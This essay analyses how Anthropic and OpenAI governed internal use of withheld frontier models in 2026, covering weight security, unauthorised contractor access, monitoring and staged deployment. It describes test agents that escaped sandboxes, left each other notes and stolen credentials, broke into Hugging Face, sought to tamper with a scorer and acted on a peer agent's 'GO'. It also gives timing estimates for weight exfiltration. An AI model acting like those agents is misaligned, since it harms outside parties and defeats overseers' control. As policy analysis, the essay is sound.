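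This suggests that the review's biggest weakness may have been the kind of work it included. The model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access it needed or when a fault stopped it from finishing. A small team could create such situations deliberately and let agents work for hours in copies of the company's systems. Anthropic has since added isolated computers, real internal code and past sessions to its automated tests, although it says imitating real use remains difficult.

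The best argument for wider access is that nobody knew beforehand which test situations to create. Hundreds of employees run into faults, permissions and odd requests that a test designer would not think of. Anthropic's small pilot with partners produced no reports of serious alignment incidents, which seems to support this argument. But the partners may have had narrower tasks and different monitoring, so their experience is a poor substitute for a trial among 50 of Anthropic's own engineers.

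Such a trial would probably have found the more common problems, and perhaps most of those on Anthropic's list, while putting fewer systems at risk. Anthropic reported no such stage between testing by a small group and wide internal use. The case therefore supports several weeks of closely monitored use on real work, but does not show that everyone needed access from the start.

### Who gained access

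Access to the model spread in stages, and by June it reached far beyond the company.

| When | Who gained access | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before February 24 | A small group at Anthropic | The 24-hour review |
| From February 24 | Staff across Anthropic and their agents | Research, coding, model training and security |
| Before April 7 | Outside testers and some partners | Safety tests and early defensive work |
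| From April 7 | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations | Finding and fixing security holes |
| From June 2 | About 150 more organisations, subject to security requirements | The same, with more infrastructure providers |

The outside testers included government organisations, which looked at hacking, weapons and loss of control. For its biology tests with human participants, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, so participants used a more dangerous version than most employees needed for their work.

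Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme for partners, who use the model to search their own software and widely used free software for flaws. The partners include Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Many had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the programme. The company promised up to $100 million in credits for further use. About 50 organisations had access by late April, including government agencies such as the National Security Agency, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

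Partners could query the model either directly through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were also partners themselves. A cloud service must either store a copy of the weights on its own machines or pass requests to another company's machines that hold one. Anthropic did not specify in its announcement which arrangement applied, or who at the three companies could access the servers.

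Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* describes the company's protections against theft of the model. Besides the bandwidth limits and two-person approval already in place in 2025, these included hardware login keys, a list of approved software for employees' computers and hourly login checks for the most powerful accounts. Their scope excluded skilled state attackers and "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

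Giving the partners access had a clear benefit, because software owners usually have to fix their own software. Anthropic's staff had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla said it had used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. By June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Finding flaws had become easier than checking and repairing them, which gave Anthropic a reason to involve more software owners.

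The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* says that in April the US administration objected to a plan that would have brought the number of organisations with access to about 120, because it was worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power. Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On June 2, after further talks with the government, Anthropic announced an expansion about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed.

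### The unauthorised users

On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private chat channel had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day it was announced. The channel's members collected information about unreleased AI models. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access and a guess about the model's online location to reach the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The users reportedly had not tried to attack anyone with the model. At the time, Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems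 and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

Later reporting confirmed that contractors got into Mythos Preview in April through the flaw and the API key described earlier. This was probably the same incident as in the early reports, since both accounts involve contractors and a model outside their assigned work, and the two weeks of access in the later account match the time between Anthropic's announcement and Bloomberg's report. The early reports emphasised a guessed address, but that would not normally have been enough without credentials that the system accepted.

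Neither account reports stolen weights, so "leak" is misleading. But the users could keep the model's answers, which may have included useful information about software flaws, and someone with criminal intent could have done considerable damage with two weeks of queries.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such an incident was bound to happen. He thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each new partner made a leak more likely. He also said China must already have breached the model if a random online group could, but he offered no direct evidence. He is right that wider access makes a leak more likely, but this incident came through people whose work did not require the model. Anthropic could have prevented it without removing any partners or researchers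 by keeping Mythos Preview on a service that contractors' credentials could not access.

### The June release

On June 9, nine weeks after announcing that it would withhold Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, but not the Preview itself. Fable 5 was based on a newer model. Anthropic also offered that model to its existing partners as Claude Mythos 5, without the safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company went from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version.

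The underlying model was no less dangerous than before, but the controls between it and its users had changed. Anthropic found Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking and slightly worse in overall alignment, and was less sure than before that the model could not help skilled groups develop new biological weapons. Fable 5 came with separate AI systems, called classifiers, that looked for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, attempts to distill the model, and work on building competing frontier models. When a classifier detected such a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

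Anthropic said the classifiers would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outsiders it had invited to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, had not found one in more than 1,000 hours. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during a short test, and Anthropic thought universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to rule out completely. The company also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including requests made through other companies' cloud services. This would help it spot attacks spread over many separate requests, which a classifier checking one conversation might miss.

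The timing is still hard to explain. Only a week earlier, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release, which it wanted to be both strong and precise. By its own account, the safeguards it released were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests, so it may have settled for strong safeguards and put off making them more precise. It also expected many other companies to have similarly capable models within six to twelve months, so withholding its own could gain defenders only limited time. Soon after the release, a US export control order forced it to temporarily suspend both new models.

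Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, and a stolen copy of those weights would not include the classifiers. After June 9, Anthropic had to protect weights at least as dangerous as those it had withheld in April, while using them to serve the general public.

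## OpenAI's test break-ins and the model it held back in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. Most of the activity at Hugging Face came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Only a small number of employees used it, far fewer than had access to Mythos Preview at Anthropic. But limiting the number of employees does not limit the number of agents, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for its tests.

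### What the agents did at Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find security flaws in software and exploit them. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, but could install software packages through a service that OpenAI hosted internally and many agents shared. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to get onto the internet. They also used the service as a message board to leave each other notes, tools and stolen credentials.

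OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents behaved between July 7 and 13. According to METR (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them all apart. Redwood Research counted more than 70,000 messages and files. Since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, at most about 6% of them used the board.

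About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct-looking answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it, but they wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would reject these answers. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others were looking for credentials or solutions to particular tasks. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

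The tasks contributed to the break-ins. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it rarely gave up.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of servers and took full control of at least one. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and messaging system. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20.

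### Two months of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several early signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In May, agents began leaving each other notes during training. Late that month, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet against the rules, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand what this meant.

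On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents had overloaded the package service, and it broke down. Investigators then discovered that someone had gained administrator access to the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the route the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. By the next day the agents had found new flaws and started a new board.

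The June alert suggests that running hacking tests on one's own network makes security staff more likely to dismiss a real attack, because they expect the tests to look like one. A human intruder who got into the research network that week might have passed for another ExploitGym agent.

### What they reached inside OpenAI on July 19

After July 13 the agents turned back to OpenAI's systems. On July 19 they gained full administrator access to a research cluster, the group of machines that ran the sandboxes. Some of that day's agents ran on a second internal-only model, which belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, but had different post-training. They made themselves administrators of the package service using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

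According to the technical report's timeline, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and similar credentials) from a cloud service where OpenAI stored them. Over the next two hours they took control of the underlying machines and created an administrator account. By 17:00 an agent had taken over part of the running test, including connection points that other agents were using. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

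OpenAI reported no theft of model weights, although its technical report does not explicitly rule one out. The company said the incident did not affect customer data or its products. The outside investigators could not determine whether weights were stolen, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise and nearly all their data stopped at July 13. One likely reason the weights stayed safe is that a company can run the agents' sandboxes on different machines from the model. OpenAI did not explain how well it had separated the two.

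If the separation fails, five and a half hours is about enough time to copy a two-terabyte model out of the network at 100 megabytes a second.

### The model as an insider

A withheld model has an insider's access from the day the company starts running it as an agent, even if no outsider ever takes control of it. It runs on the company's machines with at least one of the company's credentials, and nobody is surprised to see its traffic. An outsider who wants the weights must first find a way in, perhaps by bribing an employee.

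A model can put its own weights at risk without trying to steal them. In July the agents were trying to pass a test, and copying the weights would not have helped them, but several of their actions would have helped a thief. The secrets they read included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which might let an attacker interfere with the system meant to detect intruders. They also changed network settings in a way that may have exposed part of the internal research infrastructure to the internet. In an earlier run, agents had copied a key for the package service to an external site. Anyone who found the key there and could reach the service might have been able to make themselves an administrator.

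For example, one group of agents left behind keys that gave a way in, and agents running the second model found and used them days later. A foreign intelligence service that had reached the research network could have found them too.

The risks from thousands of copies of one model are also much more correlated than those from a team of human insiders. The copies have the same training, so a situation that leads one to break the rules will probably lead many others to do the same, and they can use a message board to share what they discover.

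This makes approval by a second agent a poor safeguard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as authorisation. A company that lets agents approve each other's access to sensitive systems would be relying on the same kind of exchange. Some copies refused to take part after reading the board, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack continued because the remaining agents could carry on without them.

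### Locking the research model away

OpenAI treated the research model much more strictly after the incident than Anthropic had treated Mythos Preview. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work with that family of models and locking the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. It moved the snapshots to restricted storage, deleted the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. In an update to its first public disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model "from research access".

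On July 29, six days after the lockdown, OpenAI found and shut down another snapshot from the same family. RAND's advice to keep a few central copies applies here, because a company can't lock away a copy it has forgotten about, even in an emergency, when it is presumably looking hard.

The lockdown also made the incident harder to study. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, but they could not run the research model themselves. They could see that agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for other routes, but had no way to test how much the instructions mattered by rerunning the same tasks with a clearer instruction to stop. OpenAI could have kept one copy of the model on a computer with no outside connection, where a handful of people could run such experiments. That would have required a sandbox OpenAI trusted, and in late July it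 had good reason to distrust the ones it had.

### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

While it was still investigating, OpenAI found that Astra might be dangerous enough to require new rules of its own. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

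A model's rating matters for internal use because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only for models rated "Critical". For models at the lower "High" level, it requires them only before deployment. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", and Astra was the first model it rated "Critical", so the development requirement did not apply to any of the models in the July incident.

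OpenAI responded by tightening access to Astra. It promised stronger encryption and protection of the weights, isolated test environments, and restrictions on networks and tools, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

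When OpenAI began moving work into the new, more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research, and a significant number of other projects had to wait. In effect, people who study the model regained access before many of those who use it for other purposes. This ordering does the least harm when the wait is short. If the wait lasted for months, the company would have a strong incentive to lower the standard for the remaining projects.

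According to the August post, OpenAI monitors its models with small detectors that check a model's activations at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system noticing a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

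An hour is fast for an investigation, but it may be long enough for a theft. At 100 megabytes a second, 360 gigabytes could leave in that time. On RAND's cautious assumption, a tenth of a model might be enough for a thief, which is 200 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. At one megabyte a second, less than four gigabytes would get out. Monitoring can therefore protect the weights only if the company also limits outgoing data. OpenAI's technical report lists new systems to detect exfiltration and unusual traffic volumes, along with fewer outside connections.

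By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach "Critical", but it still planned to release the model soon, at first reserving its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test modelled on the July incident, with the hardest ExploitGym tasks and tempting but forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement on the behaviour behind the incident, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour that OpenAI had not yet seen. Within four weeks the next version of Astra had run into difficulty.

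### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In the second half of September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards."

On September 28, OpenAI announced it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* calls it a choice not to release the model.

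OpenAI had also deliberately trained the July research model to be persistent. Customers want an agent that keeps working when a program crashes, but such an agent may also keep trying when it lacks permission.

Jain added that OpenAI was committed to keeping the model safe in its own testing and in users' hands. That suggests testing would continue, but in Beaumont's report she does not say whether engineers could use GPT-6.1 Astra for everyday work. Everyday work would expose the company's systems much more, because a test can run in an offline sandbox, whereas an agent that fixes the company's code needs access to that code.

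By December OpenAI's strongest public model was a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra still poses a risk, and OpenAI must keep guarding its weights unless it has deleted them. Engineers have little reason to use the older model if the newer one does the same work better, but safety researchers might still want it. Comparing the two versions could show which changes in training reduced the unauthorised behaviour, and a few people with an isolated copy could do that.

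Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, wanted companies to slow deployment while continuing the research needed to understand the risks. He compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no one would expect a carmaker to sell. The comparison fits public release better than internal use, because a car with bad brakes does no harm while parked in the factory. As METR had already explained, a model can do harm while only the company is using it, and the July agents did get out of the environment they were running in.

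On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an even earlier check. It argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The July agents had picked up some of their habits, including their use of the message board, during that kind of training, so a review before release would have come months too late to prevent this.

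### Three stages, from research to release

In October OpenAI described resuming frontier training in offline environments, after using its strongest models to look for ways out of those environments. On November 18 it combined its rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives details of the first stage.

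| Stage | What the November post requires | Related rules from August and September |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes and training without internet access. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet | Two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work |
| Internal deployment | Alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's behaviour | Monitoring whenever staff use Astra with tools |
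| External deployment | Protection against misuse and misaligned behaviour at scale | Refusals and filters for harmful hacking requests, with advanced hacking limited to approved users |

For research work, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. In that time, even a connection of one gigabyte a second would carry less than 2% of a two-terabyte model. Most of the July delay, however, came before anyone gave an order, when staff had an alert but did not yet know what it meant. The automatic stop may be the more useful change, since it doesn't depend on a person understanding what is happening.

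OpenAI relies heavily on isolation during research. It can't isolate a model as completely once employees use it for their work, because that work involves the company's code, documents and servers. Internal deployment depends more on the model behaving well and on monitors detecting when it doesn't. The model can also reach most of the company at this stage. An error in the alignment tests therefore matters more than it would in the sandbox.

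### Whether a lower bar for internal use is justified

Before August, OpenAI held internal tests to a lower standard than its products. Customers' models came with instructions to stay within bounds, a second model that reviewed risky actions, and filters for dangerous requests. The July tests had none of these. They also lacked the monitors that OpenAI already used to read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. Its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

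OpenAI had good reason to switch off the filters in July, since filters and refusals would ruin a test of hacking ability. But it had no good reason to run the tests without monitors, because a monitor that silently reads transcripts doesn't change the result. A better-isolated network wouldn't change it either. The instructions that customers' models receive are a less clear case, since they might change what a model attempts, but an evaluator could run the test both with and without them.

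There is also a case for letting employees use a model before it is ready for the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. During this use, new kinds of failure appeared that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built tests based on the failures, improved the training and monitoring, and let a limited group back in. This is close to the intermediate stage that Anthropic skipped with Mythos Preview, and it suggests that a limited group can find problems that prepared tests miss. If a model had to meet the full release standard before employees could use it, the company might learn about such failures only from its customers.

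The weakness in this argument is that people outside the company are also at risk. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests and no warning of them. For this reason, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new snapshot with an auditor, then wait before using it for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at ten days and might grow to 90, with an exception for emergencies. This would have given Anthropic at least ten days for the review it completed in one, but it would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during the kind of testing the proposal exempts. Testing needs its own rules on isolation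 and monitoring, because it is often the first time anyone sees what a model can do, and the tester may have switched off the safeguards on purpose.

Since August the two standards have moved closer together. OpenAI now treats unauthorised action by the model as a risk during development as well as after release, and it modelled its monitoring of customers' use of Astra on its internal monitoring. The internal rules are stricter in one respect, because they bar high-risk research agents from the open internet, where customers' agents may work.

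The reason a developer withheld a model determines how far it can relax the release standard for employees. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because strangers could use it to attack other people's software, which its own vetted staff are much less likely to do. OpenAI was concerned about what GPT-6.1 Astra itself might do without permission. The model would behave the same way for an employee as for a customer, and an employee's agent starts out on the company's network, nearer to the weights. Before employees use GPT-6.1 Astra for everyday coding, it should therefore have to meet at least the standard it failed for release. Researchers can reasonably study a model that falls short of that standard if they work offline, on machines that hold no company secrets.

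## Anthropic's controls on internal use, August to November 2026

While OpenAI was tightening its rules after the July break-ins, Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of a model the public didn't know about. The company disclosed it on August 14 in a 186-page risk report. By the end of November, Anthropic had also let outside evaluators work in its offices, limited its own employees' use of a new model and postponed training the next one. Only some of these measures make a model's weights harder to steal, while the rest address other risks.

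### Model 1 and Model 2

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model kept for internal use may never get one, though Mythos Preview did. Risk reports are published on a schedule rather than when a model is released, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers both released and unreleased models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the rules for these reports, and its version 3.4 took effect on July 8.

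Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August report covers the period to July 15. If staff had started using a new model on July 16, the public might not have learned of it from a risk report for four to seven months.

The report discusses two unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his newsletter commentary on the document, describes Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely, even inside the company. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better at internal work, though the improvement is much smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index of general ability, Model 2 is only about a month of normal progress ahead. Mowshowitz suspects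 this understates its lead, because Anthropic may have built it for internal tasks rather than for a broad range of skills.

Anthropic staff use both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding and agent work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions of models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of these. It did not say in that statement that the model was too dangerous to release. Mowshowitz thinks danger is one plausible reason for withholding it, along with the model being too specialised to sell or Anthropic not wanting to speed up its competitors.

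A withheld model may be worth stealing whatever the reason for withholding it. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 without safeguards against its use for hacking only to chosen partners, and Model 2 is stronger than Mythos 5. Anthropic also mentions "many" exploratory versions, so it has many sets of weights to guard. Model 1 is probably easier to protect than Model 2, because few people use it and the company would lose little by locking it away. Locking away Model 2 would take a tool from engineers who rely on it every day.

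### Review before internal deployment

Anthropic now reviews a model before giving staff access to it, as it first did in February with Mythos Preview. According to Mowshowitz, this review is much shorter than later assessments and consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Most or all of the test results come from earlier snapshots, because the company wants a decision soon after training ends. As an added precaution, Anthropic first deployed Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls, then widened access.

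Anthropic had skipped this intermediate stage with Mythos Preview. Choosing the first users by the quality of the controls around them makes sense, because 10 people on a poorly protected network can expose a model more than 50 people on a well-protected one.

Mowshowitz was very happy to see the review but questioned its timing. If internal deployment is the greatest danger, he argued, the main review should come before widespread internal use. Anthropic's report supports his premise. The company judges that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through customers' use.

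Anthropic would lose working time in a longer review because its engineers would have to keep using the previous model. The delay would not increase the risk of theft, because fewer people and agents have access to the model during a review.

### Controls on everyday use

Anthropic has several kinds of control for models that staff are already using. The risk report distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that can block an action before it does harm.

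| Kind of control | Purpose | What it can do against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after the fact | Automated systems read records of the model's work and send worrying cases to staff, who investigate and repair any damage | Reveal a theft or preparations for one |
| Blocking classifiers | Stop a risky action by the model before it takes effect | Stop an agent on its way to the weights |
| Isolated environments | Confine the model during training, tests and some everyday work | Keep agents off the machines that store the weights |
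| Code review | Check changes to the company's software before anyone uses them | Catch a change that would expose the weights |
| Weight security | Limit who can copy the weights and how fast data can leave | Stop people and models alike from taking the file |

The first four controls mainly limit what the model does. Weight security is the only one designed from the start to stop human thieves too. Mowshowitz notes that it was still at ASL-3, one of Anthropic's safety levels. Anthropic adopted that standard in May 2025, before it had a model like Mythos Preview to protect.

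Anthropic's policy also lists what the company plans to have in place by the time its models can take over most AI research. The company wants to complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also wants to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, a term Anthropic applies to both employees and AI models. Mowshowitz thinks even the full list would not be enough, and that Anthropic is not close to completing it.

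A control also has to be switched on for everyone who uses the model. The August report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not worked on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web put the number of these chats at 133 million. The filters existed throughout those 11 months, and a reader of Anthropic's list of safeguards would have assumed they covered contractors too.

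### A risk rating of "low"

Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. It argues that current models probably can't carry out serious sabotage undetected, that the misbehaviour it knows about is unlikely to lead to catastrophe, and that its controls would probably limit the harm from most other misbehaviour.

The company considers eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe. The report treats two of them separately as irreversible threats: the model exfiltrating its own weights, and the model setting up a lasting, unauthorised copy of itself on the company's machines. For reversible threats, such as a flaw that a model has planted in the company's code, finding and fixing the problem later may be enough.

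Mowshowitz finds the argument about irreversible threats unconvincing. He doubts that Anthropic could reliably prevent exfiltration in future, and he rejects the claim that it could limit the damage afterwards. He writes that he sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 "would not be quite bad". He is right about the damage, at least if the model reached someone with the computers to run it.

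Anthropic raised the rating because of recent security incidents. During hacking tests that summer, its models had broken into real outside systems. The company found three of these cases only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the two incidents it discussed to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, which had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The post also described improvements to the company's containment and monitoring.

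Anthropic still thought that its arguments alone probably supported "very low", and it described the higher rating as a precaution. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium", but notes that nobody has strictly defined any of these terms. The rating covers harm that a model causes through its own misaligned behaviour, not the likelihood that a foreign intelligence service will steal Model 2.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

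Outsiders had little means of checking Anthropic's account. METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the report itself, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they cannot find out whether the controls in the table work as Anthropic describes them.

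Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside assessors should work inside the company with the same access as employees. Many of the risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as how staff respond when a model does something worrying, as on the model. Apollo says that tests of the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here, since it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the July timeline supports its argument.

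On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment, space in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

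These evaluators are insiders in the security sense. Anthropic gave them deep access because it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. The unpublished information, which a spy would also want, includes material that could help malicious actors and commercially sensitive details, such as those about training and computing power.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the added risk to the weights. If 50 people have weight access and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a breach, adding six evaluators raises the yearly chance of a breach from 4.9% to 5.4%. This is probably an overestimate, because people can work like ordinary employees without being able to copy the weights. Anthropic also reduces the risk by supplying the equipment, so the evaluators don't bring in the weaknesses of their own laptops.

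The risk to know-how is harder to limit, because evaluators will still know what they learned about how Anthropic trains its models after they return the laptop. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, which keeps secrets out of published reports but also gives the company some control over what the public learns. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

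The case for letting in six people is strong. They are a small addition to a company that has hired thousands, and they are more likely than readers of a risk report to discover that a safeguard doesn't cover some group of users. The case would be weaker if Anthropic admitted a dozen organisations with 50 people each and gave them all access to everything. Anthropic could avoid this by limiting access to what each assessment needs, for example by giving biology specialists only the access needed for a biology assessment.

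### Four delays at four points in a model's life

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow AI's capability gains so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published on November 30, proposes principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic had already done voluntarily.

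The second essay announced four separate delays, which some press reports conflated. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release and its use by employees. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the six-week delay applied to pretraining. The difference matters for the risk of theft, because there are no weights to steal before pretraining.

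Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Johnson quotes Amodei explaining that the company's classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. Eadicicco (2026) writes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

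The pause closes public access to the new models but leaves internal access open. Anthropic also doesn't have to load the weights onto the servers it would need for millions of customers, so an attacker has fewer machines to try. The lost sales also affect security, because a company that can't sell a model can earn back the cost of training only by using the model itself, which gives it another reason to use the model as widely as possible internally.

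Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, limiting its staff's use of the model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Amodei lists this delay separately from the pause in releases, so the delay was not simply a consequence of the pause.

Of the four steps, this one most reduces the number of people and agents that can reach an existing model. It helps more when the first group is smaller. About eight of the agents in the earlier bandwidth example could work continuously within RAND's proposed limit on outgoing data, or about 80 if the company compressed their text to a tenth of its size. A small pilot could therefore run under a limit that would be impossible for the whole company.

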